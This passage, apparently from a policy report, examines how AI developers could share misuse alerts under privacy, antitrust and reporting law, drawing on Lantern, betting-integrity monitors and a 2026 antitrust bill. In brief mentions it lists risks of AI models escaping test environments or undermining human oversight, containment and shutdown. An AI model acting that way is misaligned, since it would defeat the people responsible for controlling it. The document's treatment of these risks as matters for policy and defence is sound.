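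If the Act does apply, the exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property fits distillation better than most other misuse, because a company that copies Claude harms Anthropic. Someone who uses Claude to plan a poisoning mainly harms strangers, so Anthropic would find it harder to argue that it had to send the conversation to Google to protect its own property. The exception is therefore less useful in the cases that matter most to the public. A developer can ask for consent in its terms, but a court may doubt that accepting a long document with one sentence about sharing means a user has agreed to let competitors see private conversations.

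The Act's definition of contents includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so even a reviewer's paraphrase of what a user asked for could count. This affects the written summaries that A, B and E gave a specialist in the case of the 21 accounts. Before members exchange such summaries, their lawyers should decide which exception applies. In ordinary cases it is safer for a developer to send payment or network details with a broad label such as "fraud", and to describe the technique in a separate report that doesn't refer to any particular conversation. However, a label also gives some information about the substance, and the Act doesn't specify how general the label has to be.

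### Comparing customers without exchanging lists

Suppose A has two suspicious e-mail addresses and wants to know whether either belongs to a customer of B. A could send B the addresses, but this would expose both people even if neither was B's customer. It would be much worse for B to send A its customer list, because that would expose every customer on it.

Hashing the addresses first, as many companies would suggest, would let B look for matching hashes but would do little to hide the addresses, because identities, like short prompts, are easy to uncover by hashing guesses. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion a second would test them all in ten seconds. E-mail addresses are more varied, but a guesser can start with the millions that have leaked from other websites.

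The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warns companies not to treat hashed data as anonymous. It accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of sending hashed e-mail addresses to Facebook while knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation keeps outsiders from recovering the original data by guessing, but every member needs the key to compare hashes, so any member could still recover the data that way.

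Private set intersection solves most of this problem. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one common version, each party scrambles the entries with its own secret number, and the order in which they do this doesn't affect the result.

In an example with very small numbers, A suspects Ana and Ben, and B's customers are Ben and Cat. Both companies use the same public rule to turn each address into a number, which gives 5 for Ana, 7 for Ben and 13 for Cat. To scramble a number, a company raises it to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. A's secret power is 3 and B's is 5.

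1. A scrambles its two numbers. Ana's 5 becomes 10 (5³ = 125, which leaves 10), and Ben's 7 becomes 21. A sends 10 and 21 to B.
2. B scrambles these again with its own secret and returns them in the same order. Ana's is now 19 and Ben's is 14.
3. B also scrambles its own customers' numbers. Ben's 7 becomes 17 and Cat's 13 becomes 4. B sends these to A in random order.
4. A scrambles them again and gets 14 and 18.

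The number 14 appears in both final lists, so A knows that Ben is B's customer. It learns nothing about Cat except that B has another customer. B doesn't learn whom A suspects. A can now send B an alert about Ben without revealing Ana's name.

This works because (7³)⁵ and (7⁵)³ are both 7¹⁵. Anyone could work out the secrets in this example by trying a few powers, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. B can't test guesses about A's list on its own, because it would need A's secret.

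The method is practical for large lists. If each scrambled entry takes up 32 bytes, a list of 100 million customers is 3.2 gigabytes. But the method finds only exact matches, so it misses a user who has a new address, and members have to agree on details such as whether to ignore capital letters. Payment cards may work better, since they are harder to replace.

It also can't verify that A's entries are genuine. A could enter the addresses of a million potential customers and learn which ones use B. The agreement should therefore cap the number of entries, require each to come from a case that staff have reviewed, and let an auditor check a sample. Even a match on a genuine entry reveals something private about Ben to A, so A still needs a legal basis for checking.

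### Lantern

The nearest precedent for sharing account-level signals between platforms is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched in 2023 to fight online child sexual abuse. When a member company finds abuse, it uploads signals that could help other members detect that abuse on their own services. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Lantern had 31 members at the end of that year, including three financial institutions.

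Companies must pass a review before they can join Lantern. They must have trained staff who can investigate signals and a privacy policy that tells users how they share information. They must manually review each signal before uploading it, and sharing it must be necessary and proportionate. Lantern does not support automatic enforcement. A company that receives a signal must carry out its own review and may act only if the user has broken that company's rules.

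In one case, Meta shared signals from a police investigation, and Block used them to find 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Block could see the payments, but it would have had trouble recognising what they were for without Meta's information. An AI developer that sees only one part of a dangerous task would have similar trouble recognising its purpose without information from other developers.

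Companies shared 983,602 signals through Lantern in 2025:

| Type of signal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web links | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

Account information is a tiny share of all signals, but it makes up nearly all of those about abuse that happens in conversation. It accounted for 2,283 of the 2,375 signals about grooming and 1,173 of the 1,215 about sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images. These cases often involve no known file or link to search for. AI misuse also happens in conversation, so an exchange that excluded account information would probably miss a lot of it.

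Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, beyond those the original company had dealt with. The figure in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* was 102,082. The Tech Coalition says that reporting is voluntary and that changes between years partly reflect how companies track results, so the fall doesn't prove that Lantern became less useful. The 2025 report doesn't give the number of users whom companies restricted by mistake or the number who appealed successfully, which a designer most needs to know about account-level sharing.

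Before the launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess Lantern's effect on human rights. BSR's main criticism was that signals lose context as they move between platforms, which makes mistaken bans more likely, and that a mistaken ban does more harm when several companies impose it. It also warned that legal pressure could lead companies to act automatically on every signal. Full openness could help offenders learn to manipulate the system, so BSR suggested giving some details only to selected outsiders.

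Lantern also limits government involvement more than IBIA does. Its members agree to refuse direct contributions to the database from governments, and they must disclose any government request for access within 14 days, according to BSR. Members still report abuse to the authorities themselves.

AI developers can borrow most of Lantern's rules, but would apply them to less clear-cut cases. A reviewer can often recognise child abuse material on sight, and there is no innocent reason for selling it. A request to modify code or explain a chemical reaction is often ambiguous, so losing its context does more damage.

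### A blacklist without appeal?

Critics can reasonably object that such exchanges create a secret blacklist. Suppose a toxicologist asks one chatbot about poisons, a reviewer misunderstands, and within a week three companies have closed the toxicologist's accounts. None of the companies mentions an alert, and each appeal goes to a company that thinks the other two have confirmed its suspicion. If the toxicologist needs these models for work, this is a serious punishment imposed without a hearing.

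Mistakes like this could be common. In the earlier calculation where 30% of the developers' false alarms overlap, two developers that closed every matching account would shut out 162 malicious users and about 260 ordinary ones.

The usual reply is that each company decides for itself, as Lantern requires. That helps only if the recipient genuinely reviews the account. A reviewer who knows that a competitor has banned someone may look for reasons to agree, and closing an account is easier to defend than leaving it open. The alert should therefore describe the evidence without saying what the sender did about the account, unless the recipient needs to know to avoid a tip-off. Members should move that entry from the alert form to a note that the recipient opens after its own review. They should also count how often a recipient decides that a matching account is innocent. If this almost never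 happens, either the alerts are extremely accurate or recipients are approving them without a real review.

Entries can also expire, so that an old suspicion doesn't count against someone indefinitely and a new alert requires new evidence. But deleting an entry from the shared system doesn't reopen an account that a company closed because of it, so each company should review its restriction when the entry expires.

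Members that opened an alert also need to receive any correction to it. In 2025 companies removed 44,210 signals from Lantern, 453 of them account information, either because the retention period had ended or for other reasons under its rules. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. The Tech Coalition then keeps only the date and the type of signal. That protects privacy, but it means the Tech Coalition has no record of whom to warn if the signal was wrong. An AI exchange should keep a list of the members that opened each alert until the correction has reached them all. Any member that acted on the alert should then have to review the account again within a few days.

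The most important reply is that users can contest a decision, but only if they know that an alert played a part. A company should tell a restricted user that information from another company contributed, and explain how to challenge the decision. It may need to delay this notice during an investigation, but the delay should have an end date that only a senior person outside the misuse team can extend. If the outside reviewer proposed earlier finds that the alert was wrong, every company that received the alert should receive the finding, so that the user doesn't have to contest the same alert at each one.

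These measures would make an exchange fairer than the informal alternative, in which an employee warns a friend at another company and nobody keeps a record. But a user under secret investigation still can't answer undisclosed evidence, and some innocent people will lose access for weeks. This is another reason to begin customer-level sharing with serious cases, where the possible harm justifies that risk.

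### Clause-by-clause checklist

The time limits below are starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | What it should say | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Members are joint controllers, and so is the coordinator if it decides what is suspicious | IBIA, adapted |
| Data covered | One schedule for techniques and patterns, another for listed customer indicators; no conversation text | New |
| Legal basis | A written assessment for each purpose before sharing starts, and a plain notice in every member's terms | GDPR |
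| Contents | No summary of a user's conversation unless a lawyer has identified the exception that allows it | Stored Communications Act |
| Quality | A person reviews every customer indicator before it goes out | Lantern |
| Permitted uses | Detecting and stopping misuse; no sales, product planning or general model training | IBIA's staff betting rule |
| Matching | Private set intersection for identities, with a cap on entries and sample audits | New |
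| Action | Each recipient reviews the account itself and acts only under its own terms | Lantern |
| Outside bodies | The coordinator may sign memoranda, but the developer approves each referral that identifies its customer | IBIA, narrowed |
| Transfers abroad | Standard contractual clauses between members as well as with outside bodies | IBIA, extended |
| Security | Named staff, encryption, access logs, audits, control over subcontractors, and notice of a breach within 24 hours | IBIA, with a deadline |
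| Expiry | An end date for every indicator, at most 12 months away without new evidence | Lantern, with a fixed limit |
| Corrections | The sender corrects an error within two days; recipients review affected accounts within five | New |
| Users' rights | Any member accepts a complaint; the user learns that an alert played a part and can go to an outside reviewer | IBIA, extended |
| Liability | The user can recover the full loss from any responsible member, which then recovers the others' shares | IBIA |
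| Breach of the agreement | Suspension or expulsion for misusing signals, leaking alerts or ignoring corrections | IBIA, extended |

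## Keeping the exchange within competition law

An agreement can comply with privacy law, which protects the people named in an alert, and still break competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law. Competition law protects the members' customers, who benefit when developers have to compete on price and quality. It applies whenever competitors cooperate, even if they are cooperating against criminals.

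### Why exchanges between competitors draw scrutiny

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts apply it in two ways. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by showing that the agreement had benefits. They judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

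Exchanges of information usually come under the rule of reason. They worry regulators because they can have the same effect as an agreement. Suppose two developers both charge $10 for the same amount of use, and one tells the other that it will charge $12 from next month. The other can now raise its price too without fear of losing customers, although neither has promised anything. Sharing release dates, computing capacity or the terms of large contracts can have a similar effect. A misuse alert doesn't need any of this information, but it could include some by accident, for instance if a developer mentions that a suspicious customer accounted for a tenth of its revenue.

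A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. According to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, boycotts are usually illegal per se, and so is a joint refusal to make certain products. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in 1985. It held that a buying cooperative could expel a member without automatically breaking the law, unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something the member needed to compete. The leading AI developers together probably have market power, so they can't rely much on that ruling.

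A good safety argument does not by itself make the exchange lawful either. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a developer's lawyer also has to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal agencies do not.

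### From attack patterns to delayed releases

Sharing an attack pattern carries the least competition-law risk, because a description of how someone got round a safeguard contains no pricing information and each developer decides for itself how to respond. The sender should still remove anything that reveals the abilities or release date of an unreleased model.

Sharing a customer's name is riskier, but the Supreme Court allowed a similar exchange in 1925. Builders could order cement for a particular job at a guaranteed price, and some ordered cement for the same job from several manufacturers. If the market price rose, they took more cement at that guaranteed price than the job needed. Each manufacturer saw one ordinary order, just as each operator in the Qatar tennis case saw a few ordinary bets. The manufacturers' association pooled details of these contracts so that members could find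 the duplicates, and the Court held that sharing information to prevent fraud was lawful.

The cement makers were protecting themselves from fraud, whereas an AI alert often protects third parties. The precedent therefore fits alerts about distillation and stolen payment cards better than alerts about weapons research. The precedent also depended on members being free to decide how to respond.

If developers agree to ban the customer, they lose that argument. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that this was an illegal boycott, and would have been even if copying had been unlawful in every state. AI developers that jointly refused to serve a company because it had distilled their models would be doing much the same thing.

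Members should therefore review matching accounts separately, as Lantern's rules already require for fairness. If they all close an account after reading the same alert, that alone doesn't prove an agreement. A message from the coordinator saying everyone else has closed it would be much stronger evidence of one. Records showing that members sometimes kept a matching account open would help the defence.

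An agreement to delay a release is the riskiest example, because limiting output is a classic cartel practice. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself to pause, under public pressure, there is little legal risk. If they sign a formal agreement, a court might find it illegal per se. The scheme is easier to defend if each developer contracts separately with a common auditor, but one company's failed test still delays another company's product.

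Felstead also notes that the same commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Members of an alert exchange could make an anticompetitive agreement by accident. Suppose a new attack works on every member's model, and someone on a call says, "We'll hold our release until it's fixed if you hold yours." Any developer may delay its own release in response to the report, but it shouldn't make that decision conditional on a competitor's. The coordinator should end that part of the call.

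### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from making agreements or engaging in "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination short of an agreement, so developers can't avoid the rule by putting nothing in writing. A regulator doesn't have to prove the effects of conduct whose object is to restrict competition, such as price-fixing.

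This resembles the two American tests, but under European law even the most serious category of restriction can be defended. Under Article 101(3), companies can justify a restriction if they prove that it improves production, distribution or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. The test is demanding, but companies whose exchange reduces fraud or improves safeguards could cite those benefits in their defence.

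A company can also breach competition law just by receiving information from a competitor. European courts presume that the company takes account of that information if both are still in the market. A developer that finds a competitor's release plans in an alert should object in writing, tell the coordinator and keep the plans away from its product staff.

The most useful European precedent is probably a 2006 judgment about a Spanish credit register, in which lenders could check how customers had handled earlier loans. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a register doesn't, in principle, have the effect of restricting competition if three conditions hold:

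- The market is not highly concentrated.
- The register doesn't let lenders identify each other.
- All lenders can use it on terms that don't discriminate.

An AI exchange would have trouble meeting the condition on market concentration, since only a handful of companies sell the most advanced models. It could come closer to meeting the condition on identity if the coordinator replaced the sender's name on the alert form with a reference number before circulating it, and relayed questions between the sender and recipients. Readers may still guess who sent an alert about an unusual product, but most alerts would reveal less about who serves whom.

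The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking Article 101. An exemption passed by the US Congress wouldn't prevent such a fine, so developers with European customers need to comply with both US and EU competition law.

### What betting operators keep from each other

IBIA already separates what competitors need to know from what only a reviewer needs. Every member sees the alert, but details of stakes and accounts can go to IBIA's officer alone.

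Suppose one operator took €40,000 on an obscure tennis match and another took €3,000. The officer needs both figures to judge whether the betting was suspicious, but the operators only need to hear whether IBIA found it suspicious. If they also saw each other's figures, after a few dozen alerts they could estimate each other's share of the tennis market.

AI developers could divide the details of an alert in a similar way:

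| Detail | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Attack pattern, dates, permitted search terms | Duty contacts at every member |
| Exact traffic, if needed to judge the case | The coordinator |
| Name of a business customer whose account someone stole | The coordinator, unless another member needs it to protect that customer |
| What the customer paid | Normally nobody outside the sender |
| Prices, release plans, spare computing capacity | Nobody outside the sender |

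This arrangement only works if the coordinator is careful too, because competitors can collude through a go-between without speaking to each other. A coordinator who told each developer how the others planned to respond could become such a go-between. The coordinator should also not work for any member while in that role.

Some gambling regulators, such as Indiana's and Ontario's, require operators to take part in this exchange. An operator accused of conspiracy there can point out that its licence required the report, though a duty to report unusual betting doesn't excuse a conversation about odds or bonuses. AI developers have no comparable duty to warn each other, so they would have to defend a voluntary exchange.

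No competition authority appears to have published a decision on a betting integrity monitor. IBIA has run openly since 2005, so the absence of a decision is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't amount to approval, because authorities investigate only a small share of the arrangements they could.

### What American agencies have said since 2014

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that some companies hesitated to share cyber-threat information with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust, a worry AI developers now have too. That April the agencies declared that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts. They reasoned that such information is usually technical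 and very different from prices or business plans, a description that also fits AI attack patterns well.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber-threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other, for a cybersecurity purpose. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed the law's limits very much, but it made them far clearer.

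The 2015 Act was due to expire in September 2026, but *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described it as nearing its sunset on November 13, so it was apparently extended again. In December, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reported that the government's shortage of threat information could get worse if a key law expired. A company that relies on the 2015 Act should check its current end date and plan for its expiry.

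It isn't clear how much of an AI exchange the Act covers. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that its wording already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, while Just Security says it doesn't cover the current risks. Both could be partly right, because a network address used by hackers who write malware with a chatbot looks like a cyber-threat indicator, but a series of questions about growing a dangerous virus doesn't.

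In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, because they considered them out of date. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for cooperation that was unlikely to do harm. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the agencies had offered no replacement.

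Early in 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to write new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, RAND and several other groups asked them to cover AI safety or security. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. But that same month Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but also to stop companies from breaking the law on information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The inquiry doesn't seem to have produced any guidelines yet, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

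The best public evidence that this uncertainty matters is the congressional testimony of Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director. Meserole said the Forum's members had taken a conservative approach "to even have a conversation about how to identify distillation" and had not discussed how to counter it at all, because of antitrust concerns. This fits with Bloomberg's report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect distillation, since detecting it and agreeing on how to respond carry different risks.

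Meserole has first-hand knowledge, but also speaks for companies that would gain from an exemption. The testimony is evidence that lawyers are cautious, but it doesn't establish that the law forbids these conversations. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor but acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

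### What the 2026 bill would protect

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The House version has nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. Senator Banks's office (2026) calls the bill a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor". A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct if it meets stated conditions.

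The bill covers six risks. In short, they are that an AI system could:

- be stolen, distilled, weaponised or deployed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity one of them owns, controls or directs, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health;
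- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down;
- improve itself, or help AI improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of those harms or serves one of the four countries.

Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance about these risks if they did so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with them, which means that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action could have another purpose. A company that receives information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The access logs and restricted list of readers proposed for the data agreement would probably be a good start toward those controls.

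If someone sues, the company has to prove its good faith and exclusive purpose on the balance of probabilities. This weakens the protection, because a developer might spend a lot of time and money defending a case it eventually wins.

Proving the purpose could be especially hard for distillation, because stopping the copier protects both national security and the developer's revenue. A plaintiff would argue that revenue was more than an insubstantial part of the reason for sharing. Under the labeling proposed earlier, which marks each signal as commercial copying or danger to the public, developers would have to consider this question before sending an alert. But a signal is often both, and the sender's own label doesn't prove the sender's purpose.

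The information-sharing protection doesn't cover price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Developers could therefore warn each other about a customer, but the protection wouldn't cover an agreement to ban that customer.

The bill would separately let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait before acting, and the notice would not be made public. The department could ask a court to stop the arrangement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the department showed that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall.

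The list of excluded conduct may leave a gap because, as written, it applies only to information-sharing, while the clause on delays also covers agreements "otherwise limiting" the use of AI. Companies might argue that a joint ban on a dangerous customer limits use, and that notifying the department is enough to protect the ban. A court might reject this argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by applying the exclusions to both clauses and writing a specific exception for pauses.

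The table tests the bill against the kinds of signal in this exchange.

| Subject of the alert | Would the bill protect the exchange? |
|---|---|
| Accounts seeking help with a biological weapon | Yes, if the model could give substantial help |
| A model that escapes from its test environment | Probably, as a loss of control |
| Serious malware | Probably, though the bill doesn't define an offensive cyber weapon |
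| Distillation by a company in China | Probably, if the developer can show state control or direction, or another covered danger |
| Distillation by a company in a friendly country | Only if it creates a substantial risk of one of the listed harms |
| Propaganda by a covered government | Perhaps, if it significantly threatens national security |
| Romance scams, card fraud and other ordinary fraud | Probably not |

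The bill doesn't cover every company based in China, so the row on Chinese companies is less straightforward than the political debate suggests. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, presents the bill as an answer to industrial-scale copying by foreign adversaries and cites the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported. But a developer whose model was copied by a private Chinese company might be unable to prove that the state owned, controlled or directed that company. It would then have to show that the copying created one of the other dangers.

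The safe harbour leaves out fraud, but that doesn't make fraud alerts illegal, and the cement case suggests that many of them are lawful. Cautious lawyers might still allow only what the safe harbour names. A proxy network can also carry distillation, fraud and harmless requests at once, so a developer would have to judge whether the fraud was an insubstantial part of the alert. Sending a separate alert for each kind of misuse would help where the evidence can be divided.

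In September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. But that bill was still before Congress in early December, and the exemption has no legal force unless it is enacted. The separate bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. For now, developers should plan as though there is no exemption.

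### Do developers need an exemption?

Supporters' main argument is speed. A researcher who finds a weakness that affects several companies' models may need to call a colleague at a competitor that day, and a lawyer who has to study the facts of each case will often say no. Start-ups also have less money for legal advice. Agency guidance can't fully solve this, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Just Security adds that Congress took 20 months to follow the 2014 statement with the 2015 Act, and that AI is developing too quickly for a similar delay.

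The article is hardly neutral, because it was written by people who developed a proposal of this kind through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Its argument about speed is still good for urgent calls between researchers, but it is weaker for a standing exchange, whose members can get legal advice on the alert form once and then reuse the form.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. The most common answer was that guidance would help, though some thought existing law was enough. One said that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can fix an outdated statute. The experts were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is much harder to defend than sharing alerts, so they may not oppose a law limited to alerts.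 Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that companies have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument over a waiver.

Another of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. For example, in the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit tried to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used safety code because they feared the competition. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, which may have been a real risk, but they also packed the standards body's annual meeting with new members whose only job was to vote against it. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel companies weren't immune from antitrust liability.

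An AI exchange could go wrong in a similar way. Its members might describe a cheaper competitor's methods as dangerous. They might also send so many alerts about a company reselling access to several models that all its suppliers drop it. An outside audit of how often alerts concern competitors would make this harder to hide.

The political objections became sharper after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. Ferguson, speaking personally, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulation together, because both could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI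 Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes the term "moat-digging", which means creating barriers to keep competitors out, to the administration.

These critics have a strong case against a broad exemption for a slowdown. If a few rich companies agreed to stop developing better models, they would save a lot of money and customers would have no alternative. The objection is much weaker against alerts about stolen cards or attempts to build weapons, because sharing those alerts doesn't require anyone to produce less.

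Congress could therefore separate the two parts of the bill and pass the one on information-sharing first. Sharing information is much safer than coordinating releases, and the debate over releases shouldn't delay it. Supporters would argue, perhaps rightly, that sharing isn't enough. If several companies have equally capable models, a copier needs access to only one of them, so limiting early access works only if all the companies do it. That is a reason to debate coordinated releases on their own merits.

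### Permission from a state

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law, even if Congress doesn't act. The proposal relies on the state action doctrine, under which federal antitrust law doesn't apply to certain restrictions that a state imposes as part of its own policy. The Sling traces the doctrine to a 1943 Supreme Court decision.

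A state can give private companies immunity from federal antitrust law only if it clearly states a policy of replacing competition with regulation and actively supervises what the companies do. Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?* describes a case in which a city let drivers bargain collectively. The city relied on a state law about safe and reliable transport, but that law didn't mention replacing competition with collective bargaining, so the court denied the city's rule immunity. A state law that merely told AI companies to cooperate on safety could fail to provide immunity for the same reason.

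Supervision would be even harder for an alert exchange. The Supreme Court has said that a state supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure that led to it. An official could review a delayed release by reading the companies' reasons and approving or rejecting the delay. Meaningful review of alerts might require an official to see evidence about individual customers, and the limits on giving customer records to the government would then apply again. State permission therefore looks more useful for occasional joint delays than for routine alerts. It also wouldn't protect anyone under European law.

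### Starting without an exemption

A group of developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. In a 2014 review of a similar service, the department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it had no present intention of challenging TruSTAR, a planned exchange of cyber-threat information. The developers should submit the actual agreement, the alert form and the rules about which details go only to the coordinator, because the department's answer will be vague if the request lacks these specifics.

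Just Security objects that reviews take months. That is a serious problem for an urgent discovery, but not for a permanent exchange, which will take months to set up anyway. A favourable letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or prevent the department from changing its mind, but it would give each company's lawyers more to rely on than if the department had said nothing. The European Commission can also give informal guidance on new questions, so members could send it the same documents.

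Felstead suggests another partial protection, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. According to Just Security, the Act generally won't help AI developers, because they often need to work together without a formal contract. An exchange with a signed agreement avoids that problem. The Act could plausibly cover joint work on attack techniques, but an alert about a customer is hard to describe as research, and agreements to restrict output don't qualify.

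Members can share attack patterns under the first schedule of the data agreement while they wait for answers. A competition lawyer should attend their early meetings and explain which subjects to avoid. Members can start sharing customer-level alerts once the lawyers have approved the form. They should not discuss joint bans or release dates in the exchange.

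## Reporting to regulators and police

Members of an exchange can close a dangerous user's accounts, but only authorities can search a house, arrest someone or order another company to correct its model. To act, they need someone to report the case. Betting operators in Britain and Malta must report as soon as they suspect that an event is fixed. AI developers mostly have to report only after serious harm, and the law usually lets them decide what to do about a customer who seems dangerous but hasn't hurt anyone.

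### What betting operators must report

In Britain, reporting is a condition of an operator's licence. An operator must tell the Gambling Commission about any information that makes it suspect a gambling offence or that might lead the Commission to void a bet. It must do this "as soon as reasonably practicable", with no set number of days. For sports on an official list, it must also tell the governing body about suspected breaches of that sport's betting rules.

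Malta, where many online operators hold licences, has more specific rules. The Malta Gaming Authority's *Guidance Paper on the Suspicious Betting Reporting Requirements* defines irregular betting as betting that departs from the usual pattern. If public information can't explain it, the operator must treat it as suspicious and report it immediately, or within three days at the latest. The three days start when the operator first notices the irregular betting, so a slow internal review doesn't extend the deadline. Operators have had this duty since January 2021, and the companies that supply their betting systems have had it since October 2021.

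A report covers the markets involved, the timing of the bets, the account holders' profiles and locations, any new accounts, possible links to the players and the reasons for suspicion. The operator must also list the other bodies it has told. It normally attaches the bettors' names and betting histories.

The authority then sends an alert to its other licensees without revealing who reported the case. They must reply within a week, even if they found nothing. The authority looks for links between the replies and sends a report, without personal data, to the sports body and the police, who get names only if they ask. In the third quarter of 2025 the authority shared 49 alerts, according to iGaming Capital's *Football and tennis dominate suspicious betting cases*. Thirteen led to reports to sports bodies, nine had reports still in progress, and 27 needed no report.

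A week is too long for an urgent AI case, but the order of disclosure is worth copying. An authority can usually decide whether to investigate a pattern before it learns who is involved. The main exception is a threat to someone's life, when the police need the name first.

### National platforms

A Belgian fixer can bribe a player at a tournament in Qatar while accomplices in Spain bet with an operator licensed in Malta, so no single country's police or regulator sees the whole case. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote a treaty partly to deal with such cases. Countries began signing it in 2014 at Macolin in Switzerland, and it came into force in 2019.

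Each country that joins the Macolin Convention must name a national platform to collect and analyse reports of irregular and suspicious bets. The platform issues alerts where appropriate and passes information about possible offences to the police, sports bodies or operators. It also cooperates with other countries' platforms. A platform usually brings regulators, police and sports bodies together, so an operator's report reaches someone with the power to act on it.

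Malta long objected to the Convention's definition of illegal betting, which depends on the law where the customer is. Many operators with Maltese licences take bets from customers abroad. An agreement on AI alerts could stall similarly if negotiators also tried to settle which services are legal in each country. They would do better to leave that question out.

The authorities also have to send information back, as happens in the roughly 40% of IBIA's cases that start with an outside tip. A referee may report a suspicious approach before any betting operator notices unusual bets. In cases of AI misuse, the police may find a suspect's chatbot account while searching a phone, or a hospital may identify a poison before the developer notices the conversation about it.

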